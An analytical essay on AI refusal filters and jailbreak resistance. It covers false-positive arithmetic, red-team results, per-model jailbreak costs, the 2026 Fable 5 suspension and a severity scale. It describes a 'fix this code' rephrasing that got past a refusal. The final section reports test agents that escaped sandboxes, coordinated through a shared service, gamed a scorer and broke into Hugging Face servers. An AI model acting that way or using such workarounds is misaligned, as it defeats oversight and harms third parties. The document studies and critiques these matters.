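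Refusal benchmarks don't measure what happens after a refusal. One person rephrases the question and gets an answer a minute later, while another gives up on a line of research. For an AI agent, a single refusal can end the job. If any refusal does so, an agent that works through ten steps, each with a 5% chance of refusal, will fail about 40% of the time. The benchmarks don't follow malicious users either. Marshall and colleagues count any substantial answer to a dangerous question as a failure, even if the answer is wrong, so their figures measure a model's policy and give only an upper limit on the help it provides.

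### Ten million requests a month

Benchmarks contain roughly as many dangerous requests as harmless ones, or more, but dangerous requests are rare in real use. The rarer they are, the more legitimate requests a filter wrongly flags for each malicious one it catches. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a month, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones would catch 95 and wrongly flag about 50,000. Tightening the filter so that it catches 99% and wrongly flags 2% would catch 4 more malicious requests and wrongly flag about 150,000 more legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic faced a choice of this kind when it added a classifier to Fable 5 after the model's suspension in June 2026.

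| | First filter | Tightened filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught | 95 | 99 | 4 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 200,000 | about 150,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one caught | about 530 | about 2,000 | 37,500 |

Even with the first filter, only about one blocked request in 530 is malicious. The second filter makes a far worse trade, wrongly refusing 37,500 more legitimate requests for each of the four additional malicious ones it catches. Yet it would score higher on a benchmark that used Youden's J (0.97, compared with 0.945 for the first filter), because J gives equal weight to a percentage point of malicious requests and a percentage point of legitimate ones. A company that tuned its filter to maximise J would choose the second filter without learning about the 150,000 extra refusals.

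The result depends heavily on the number of malicious requests. If there were 10,000 a month instead of 100, there would be about 375 wrongful refusals for each extra malicious request caught, compared with about 3.7 million if there were one a month. Companies have some idea of the real number from the accounts they investigate, but the four studies could not measure it. SecureBio writes only that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate.

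By the same arithmetic, a claim of permission does little to identify attackers. If all 100 malicious users claim to be authorised and one in a hundred legitimate users does too, about 100,000 of the claims are honest. Only about one claim in a thousand is a lie, so treating the claim as a warning sign would mostly punish honest people.

Wrongful refusals don't fall evenly on all users. Someone planning a holiday will almost never trigger the biology filter. Suppose that 400,000 of the 10 million requests come from professional biologists and security specialists, and that nearly all the wrongful refusals fall on them. The first filter then blocks about an eighth of their requests, and the second blocks half. A company can therefore truthfully report an overall error rate of 2% while a virologist finds the product useless. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary by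 one of the companies behind the BioSecBench study, quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who described his daily experience with the leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Boyle helped to run the study, so he is not a neutral witness.

Benchmark error rates are not reliable estimates of error rates in everyday use. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 81.5% for harmless requests in the company's own safety tests of an open-weight model. If the model failed to help with 18.5% of all ordinary requests, few people would keep using it. The test presumably contains a much larger share of awkward cases than everyday use does.

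Even 37,500 wrongful refusals for each extra person caught could be justified if one of those four people would have started an epidemic. Refusal counts alone can't settle whether they are justified, because that depends on how likely such a person is to succeed and how much harm would follow.

That defence of strict filters is weaker if a blocked user can get the same help elsewhere, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts. Even so, a less capable model may give poor answers, and a strict filter on the most capable model still denies an attacker the best help. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by only about four months. Wrongful refusals also do more harm in an emergency, such as the Hugging Face break-in or the hantavirus outbreak.

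### Vetted access

A company can avoid part of this trade-off by finding out who its users are. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which people who defend computer systems can prove their identity. OpenAI says that its classifiers refuse approved defenders less often, while requests that could cause real harm remain restricted. In April the company began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Users in the highest tiers could also get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. Approved users still get some refusals, and customers may not resell their access.

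Proof of identity is stronger evidence than a sentence in a prompt because it is harder to fake and because the company can withdraw access from someone who abuses it. In the example above, suppose vetted users account for 80% of the wrongful refusals and the company lifts the filter for them. The tightened filter then blocks about 40,000 legitimate requests a month, fewer than the looser filter did, and still catches 99 of the 100 malicious ones. But this works only if attackers can't get vetted. If five of the 100 malicious requests came from vetted accounts, the company would catch about 94, one fewer than with the looser filter and no vetting.

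Marshall and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for biology. Companies would refuse to answer the most dangerous questions, such as how to obtain live samples of the worst pathogens, for almost everyone. They would answer a middle group of questions for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. Marshall and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had systematically deployed such checks for AI in biology. They list several obstacles, including scientists who share passwords and institutions that supervise research to very different standards.

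An identity check also can't reveal what someone intends to do. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. He would have passed almost any vetting scheme. A scheme that relies on well-known institutions would also leave out many honest people, such as students, independent researchers and scientists at small laboratories in poorer countries. They would still face the strict filter, and some of them work on the diseases it is most likely to block questions about.

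## What stress tests show about each further round of hardening

Refusal benchmarks don't measure how well a model's safeguards withstand people trying to get past them. Developers and government institutes test this by red teaming, which means asking specialists to attack the safeguards and recording how much effort they need. If companies have over-polished their safeguards, each new round of hardening should cost more than the last and add less to the effort an attacker needs.

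The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It counts an attack as a strong success when the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks and counts how many they find per thousand attempts. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates how many dollars it costs to find a jailbreak by automated search. Because these tests use different attackers, seven hours in one isn't comparable with thirty in another.

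### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts attacked the biology safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. They broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. The institute credits extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of reported jailbreaks, but it does not report how much the companies spent.

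A fortyfold gain in six months doesn't look like diminishing returns, but it includes the easiest step. Closing a publicly documented hole is the equivalent of Breyer's first ninety percent. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, including the best defended.

The newest results mostly concern hacking. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's test set. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

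OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in its next model, GPT-5.6, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). At a dollar or two an hour, the search would have cost roughly $1 million. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI says it fixed the ones the institute reported.

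OpenAI also says that the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. This could mean that the old safeguards missed nine tenths of the real attacks or that the new ones block a lot of honest work. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards can cause friction for legitimate users, but the tenfold figure doesn't distinguish blocked attacks from blocked honest work.

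OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large gain for a single round, but the test is OpenAI's own and doesn't show how many legitimate requests Astra also refused.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has published the fullest cost history. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safety classifiers that the company trained on examples an AI model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody succeeded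 in an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It cost 23.7% more to run than the unguarded model and refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A version built the same way to cover all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. In an automated test, the chemical-weapons version blocked more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. Human testers in the bounty programme spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not these practical versions.

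A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put four successive designs through human testing and measured refusals on real traffic. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Refused per 10 million requests | Computing cost of the safeguard (first design = 100) |
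|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 7,300 | 100 |
| One stronger classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 3,800 | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 3,600 | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5,000 | 3.5 |

From the first design to the last, the compute used by the safeguards fell by more than 96%, refusals fell by about a third, and high-risk jailbreaks per attempt fell by 73%. If the previous generation added roughly the 23.7% reported in 2025 to the compute needed to run the model, the final version adds less than 1%. We would expect the opposite if further hardening were a case of tunnel vision.

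Anthropic's engineers changed their method, whereas in the New Hampshire cleanup the EPA could only ask for more soil to be treated in much the same way. The final classifier system uses very little compute to check signals inside the model as it writes, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier. Returns can diminish for each method even while a better method lowers the cost of all of them.

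The second design roughly halved the rate of jailbreaks but used 50% more compute. The third kept that gain with less than a fifth of the second's compute. The fourth's clear gain was a further eightfold cut in compute, though it refused about 1,400 more requests per 10 million than the third. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts against the fourth design, but they would have been expected to find only 1.7 if it were no better than the third, so the result is weak evidence of stronger protection.

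The later designs may still matter against people who keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone as skilled as the testers would have about a 17% chance of finding a high-risk jailbreak in the first design after 10,000 attempts (nearly 90 hours of work at the testers' pace), and about a 5% chance in the last. These figures are rough because the rates in the table aren't exact.

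The time needed to break the systems rose less steadily than their cost fell. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the first design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one in the second after 100 hours. No tester in the bounty programme found one in the third, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, and took 30 hours to find its one high-risk jailbreak. The 2025 prototype withstood more hours of testing, but that doesn't show the final version is weaker, because the total depends partly on how long testing lasts and the prototype refused nearly half of all requests.

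The table also leaves out salaries. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, and Anthropic hasn't said how much of their time the work took or what else they might have worked on. Even if the classifiers have become cheap, the over-polishing complaint could still apply to the time researchers spend improving them.

### Why hours are not harm prevented

Testers differ from real attackers in ways that bias the results in both directions. Sharma and colleagues told their testers how the system worked and, for most of the programme, which answers had passed. Someone trying to build a weapon would get neither kind of help and might not recognise a wrong answer. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But the 2025 programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. A government weapons programme could pay much more and would have no reason to stop at half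 the detail. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so human hours may overstate how much labour an attack requires.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% under one kind of attack and to 49% under another. BioTIER and the UK institute's measure both capture only whether a model complies, so they don't reflect this loss of capability.

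Dangerous projects also have many steps. Sharma and colleagues' most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present a similar calculation as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and an attacker who already knows some steps needs fewer answers.

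An extra hour of effort deters some attackers more than others. Raising the time needed to break a safeguard from 10 minutes to 7 hours might stop someone acting on impulse, but 7 hours is one working day for a group that has spent months planning an attack. Stress tests don't measure who would attack or what they could do with the answers.

Faults outside the classifier can also make safeguards fail. One tester in the 2025 programme seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic had installed the classifier incorrectly, which let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. GPT-5.5 had a different configuration problem, which also left the safeguards that users received unchecked. Checking the installation is probably cheaper than training a better classifier, and in cases like Anthropic's it would prevent more failures.

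### Strong biology filters and weak everything else

Results for biology are a poor guide to other subjects. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, put the effort needed to jailbreak a model at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Some companies build their extra classifiers for only one subject, which leaves the others with much weaker protection. The institute adds that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend, which would make hacking, with its many legitimate uses, harder to defend than weapons biology.

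Companies differ even more than subjects do. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI automatically combined publicly documented jailbreaks, then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance against each model. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. The costs below, from the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), are for a basic attacker using FAR.AI's own tools.

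| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The cost on Grok fell to $24 for hacking alone. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other companies already defend against. Google's result is a little surprising, since Marshall and colleagues found in early July that Gemini 3.1 Pro had become much better at refusing dangerous biology questions. FAR.AI may have tested the model before that change, or the new filter may stop plain questions but not jailbreaks.

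The zeros at the bottom of the table show only that one kind of search failed. The UK institute's experts broke GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round before launch. That fits with FAR.AI's result if automated combinations of public methods are much weaker than skilled people. OpenAI had also fixed the reported jailbreaks by the time it released the model. FAR.AI describes its ranking as a minimum standard and says that passing doesn't make a model secure.

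The strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much its developer invests in them. The UK institute compared models' capability, measured by a science test, with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and their developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

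If Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Fable from $14,200 to $28,400, an attacker who could get equally good help from Grok for $58 would be unaffected. Bringing Grok up to the level of the other two would hinder attackers far more, and according to FAR.AI it needs no new science. But no executive can move money from Anthropic's filter to xAI's, because they are separate companies. Anthropic does help its rivals somewhat by publishing how its classifiers work. A common minimum standard, such as the one FAR.AI proposes, could require companies with weaker safeguards to catch up.

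Within one company, an executive could move staff from biology safeguards that take an expert five hours to break to other safeguards that take ten minutes. This is a good idea only if failures in the weaker areas could also cause serious harm. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to break may be acceptable for requests to write insults, but it clearly isn't for requests to help attack a power grid.

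The FAR.AI results are better evidence of neglect at xAI and Google than of excess at Anthropic and OpenAI, because a model that survives every attack in a test might have just enough protection or far too much. The UK institute also gives a reason to keep hardening the most capable models even when others are weak. Strong safeguards on the best systems delay their most dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. The institute puts the gap between closed and open-weight models at four to eight months, so the delay may not last much longer.

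## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The order followed reports of a jailbreak, which Anthropic says gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. The episode therefore helps test whether blame for a visible failure makes a company work on minor gaps, as Breyer's account of regulators would suggest.

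### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only trusted organisations that look for security holes to fix them could use it. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that Anthropic described in its launch post as "stricter than would be ideal".

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around those filters. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said that officials had asked for the company's feedback.

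Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. Dario Amodei told them the problem was limited and specific, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico and Reuters. Officials finally gave the company 90 minutes.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Companies that had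 built Fable into their software risked an interruption even if all their staff were American.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, is the only outside expert known to have read the Amazon report. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her account. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable and two other Anthropic models to review it for security problems. Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and through several manual steps they turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. Such a script often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop,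 so it can look like a weapon.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable had found when given the same tasks. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tried could write that code too, and names eight, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

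Anthropic is an interested party, and its account changed slightly. On 12 June it mentioned only a few known, minor flaws, and it didn't describe the exploit code until 30 June. Moussouris supports its main points, but Anthropic chose her as a reader. According to a journalist quoted on the developer Willison's blog (2026), she said that Anthropic gave her the report and isn't paying her.

The comparison with other models is also limited to easy flaws, ones that eight other models can find or exploit. It therefore doesn't show what Fable would reveal if someone made the same request about code with a flaw that only Fable could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Moussouris argues that removing the ability behind these answers would make the model worse at fixing bugs. If she is right,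 a model that can repair obscure flaws may also reveal them to anyone who asks for a repair.

### The safety margin

Fable refused the first request because Anthropic had set its filter to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100, and the company wants to stop everything above 70. If it blocks only those requests, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 30 points gets a dangerous request through by turning a 90 into a 60. Blocking everything above 30 stops that request, but it also blocks a code review request that scores 45. The same jailbreak lowers the code review's score to 15 and gets it through. Anthropic says that all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this minor kind, which let through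 requests in the margin between the two thresholds but not the dangerous ones above it.

Soon after the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the hacking filter should block:

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing (authorised break-ins) | Block everything until the company can better identify legitimate users |
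| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, reading logs, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The margin uses little computing power, but the filters took a lot of labour. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving people from other teams. It hasn't said which teams lost staff, so outsiders can't judge what safety work, if any, the move delayed.

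### The case that the order was out of proportion

If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak provided no uplift, and the government withdrew a model used by a very large number of people for almost no security benefit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reported that more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls. They wrote that other models found flaws just as Anthropic's did, and that the controls took good tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

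Defenders probably lost more from the suspension of Mythos than from that of Fable. Mythos users had been finding weaknesses in their own systems and testing defences. The order, a measure against hackers, stopped that work for two weeks or more and so left some holes open for longer. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the former White House adviser Dean Ball found it "baffling" that the government would cut off close allies while loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China.

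The order also covered only Anthropic's models. FAR.AI's July test broke two rivals' models cheaply but not Fable. Anthropic had added its new classifier by then, so the test can't show how strong Fable's safeguards were in June. But government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department that issued the order, had seen both versions, and Anthropic reports that researchers there consider the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

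The new classifier looks over-tightened. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging, though the company doesn't say how many. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first filter too restrictive. By Anthropic's own reasoning, programmers now lose time to a filter that denies attackers help they could get from eight other models.

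Outside blame, one of Breyer's conditions for over-tightening, seems to have driven this round. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic had fixed it. If Sacks is right, the company had decided the jailbreak wasn't worth fixing, then fixed it because it couldn't otherwise sell the model. Anthropic hadn't responded to his account when Semafor published it.

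### What officials could know on 12 June

Officials had a warning from a large technology company with a financial stake in Anthropic's success, and an assurance from Anthropic, the company they were supposed to check. They had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. They could also reasonably believe Anthropic about the danger, since it described Mythos as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. According to The Decoder, Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak could become a matter of life or death.

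There was also some evidence that Fable's safeguards could fail more broadly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the model's documentation, which records that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS doesn't explain how this fits with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The institute's jailbreak may have worked on fewer subjects than a universal one would.

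Under such uncertainty, a short suspension can be sensible even if the gap turns out to be trivial. Suppose that leaving the model online with a universal jailbreak in circulation would do 100 times as much damage per day as switching it off. Switching it off is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is universal exceeds 1%. Few officials could have ruled out a 1% chance on a Friday afternoon. But the argument weakens with each day of testing, so it supports a suspension of a few days better than one of 19 days. Running the same prompts on another company's model is quick, and Anthropic says it had confirmed by the evening of the order that GPT-5.5 could match what the report showed.

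The government also had reasons unrelated to the "fix this code" request. A source told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it is unclear how they learned of this or which group it was. If that was true, limiting access made some sense, but a better classifier on Fable would not have helped, because Mythos users don't face Fable's filters. Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable before the government could set up the clearinghouse planned in an executive order of 2 June, although the order's review scheme was voluntary. One official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged their trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

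Earlier disputes between Anthropic and the administration make the motives for the suspension harder to judge. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over the military use of its models and had lobbied against the administration's attempt to override state AI laws. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part.

thezvi, who considers the jailbreak claim absurd, still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked. That is a reasonable position, because a voluntary pause of a few days would have cost much less than an order that also shut out Mythos users. But a later demand went too far. According to WIRED, as Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, summarised its report, the White House told Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak before it could return. Security experts called this technically impossible, and Anthropic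 had already said that narrow jailbreaks work against every safeguard in the industry. In the end, the government approved a model that Anthropic openly said was probably impossible to protect completely.

### What the pressure left behind

When Fable returned, Anthropic committed to giving government testers earlier access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its engineers will work alongside the testers. Anthropic also promised to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to officials quickly and to give them computing power for research. It set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme through which researchers can submit them.

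The second of these fills a gap. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, decades after the software industry built one for ordinary security flaws.

The suspension probably isn't the only reason for this. Anthropic had worked with American government testers for nearly two years, and Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the order. But the suspension's effect reached other companies. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said that this should not become the long-term default, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. If the arrangements last, they may be far more valuable than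 the patch, because safety testing before release can find dangers that no one has yet reported, which a classifier for one known technique cannot do.

### How the filters changed afterwards

Anthropic launched Fable with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. On 7 August it announced a new biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. The old filter had therefore diverted many harmless requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable answer.

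Anthropic built the new classifier without a scientific breakthrough. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules defining permitted and forbidden content, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the system. Anthropic says doing this before launch would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. The excessive blocking in June therefore came from too little work on the filter's accuracy, and more work on the same safeguard reduced the burden on honest users. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, although the company has begun to give vetted life scientists access to a less restricted one.

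The hacking filter changed with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says programmers will see about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of that reduction comes from a change of policy, so the figure doesn't measure the filter's accuracy alone. Fable is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, the main thing the Amazon researchers got it to do in June, but it is still not allowed to write exploits.

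This is fairly good evidence that the June gap had little value where finding flaws is concerned. A defender of the order could answer that Anthropic loosened the filter only after watching the model in use for two months and improving its other safeguards. That would explain a cautious start, but not why officials treated a minor breach of the margin as grounds for a recall.

### Scoring a jailbreak by severity

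Companies and governments would have less reason to treat every gap alike if they could grade them. Anthropic has drafted a scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

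| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

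The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign level 0, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

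On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would also get level 0, so in June the company trained a classifier against something its own scale treats as informational. If "fix this code" had also drawn out flaws that only Fable could find, the finding would have scored high on capability gain, and probably on breadth and discoverability too. A test on harder code would have distinguished these two cases, and officials would have learned far more from it than from another round of tightening.

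The score under the first criterion depends partly on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. If one company's model is easy to jailbreak, another company can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, and both can leave the gaps in their safeguards unfixed. The scale should compare a jailbroken model with what attackers can already get, but a safety standard also has to stop the weakest model from setting that baseline for everyone.

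The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since published a similar draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores four closely related points from 0 to 3 and also gives capability gain the most weight. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

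Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the June jailbreak minor at most, but expresses wariness about a company wanting to define what counts as serious. CNAS proposes a scale that differs usefully by also considering whether a jailbreak keeps working through long tasks that an agent carries out alone. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, so that officials need not rely on the developer's word.

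## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 reveal about neglected defences

On 26 June 2026, while the US government was keeping Fable 5 offline over a minor jailbreak, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took administrator control of a service inside the company's research network. No user had asked for this, and the filters that screen customers' requests were not involved. Developers and outside investigators have described about ten incidents since late 2025 in enough detail to identify which defence failed, and in most cases it was one that customers never see.

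### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but all the agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used this service to leave messages for each other, then exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet and look for the test answers. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

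*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three outside investigators' study of the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours and spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer.

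OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the attack and a fourth after it:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were using the message board and reaching the internet | An internal team saw this, but the managers who handled the July alerts didn't know how serious it was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
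| 5 July | Agents had taken over the package service | Staff shut it down and closed the known holes, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Agents were misusing internal credentials | Staff stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI saw the first warning sign more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and the second two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses mainly on the failure to act on them.

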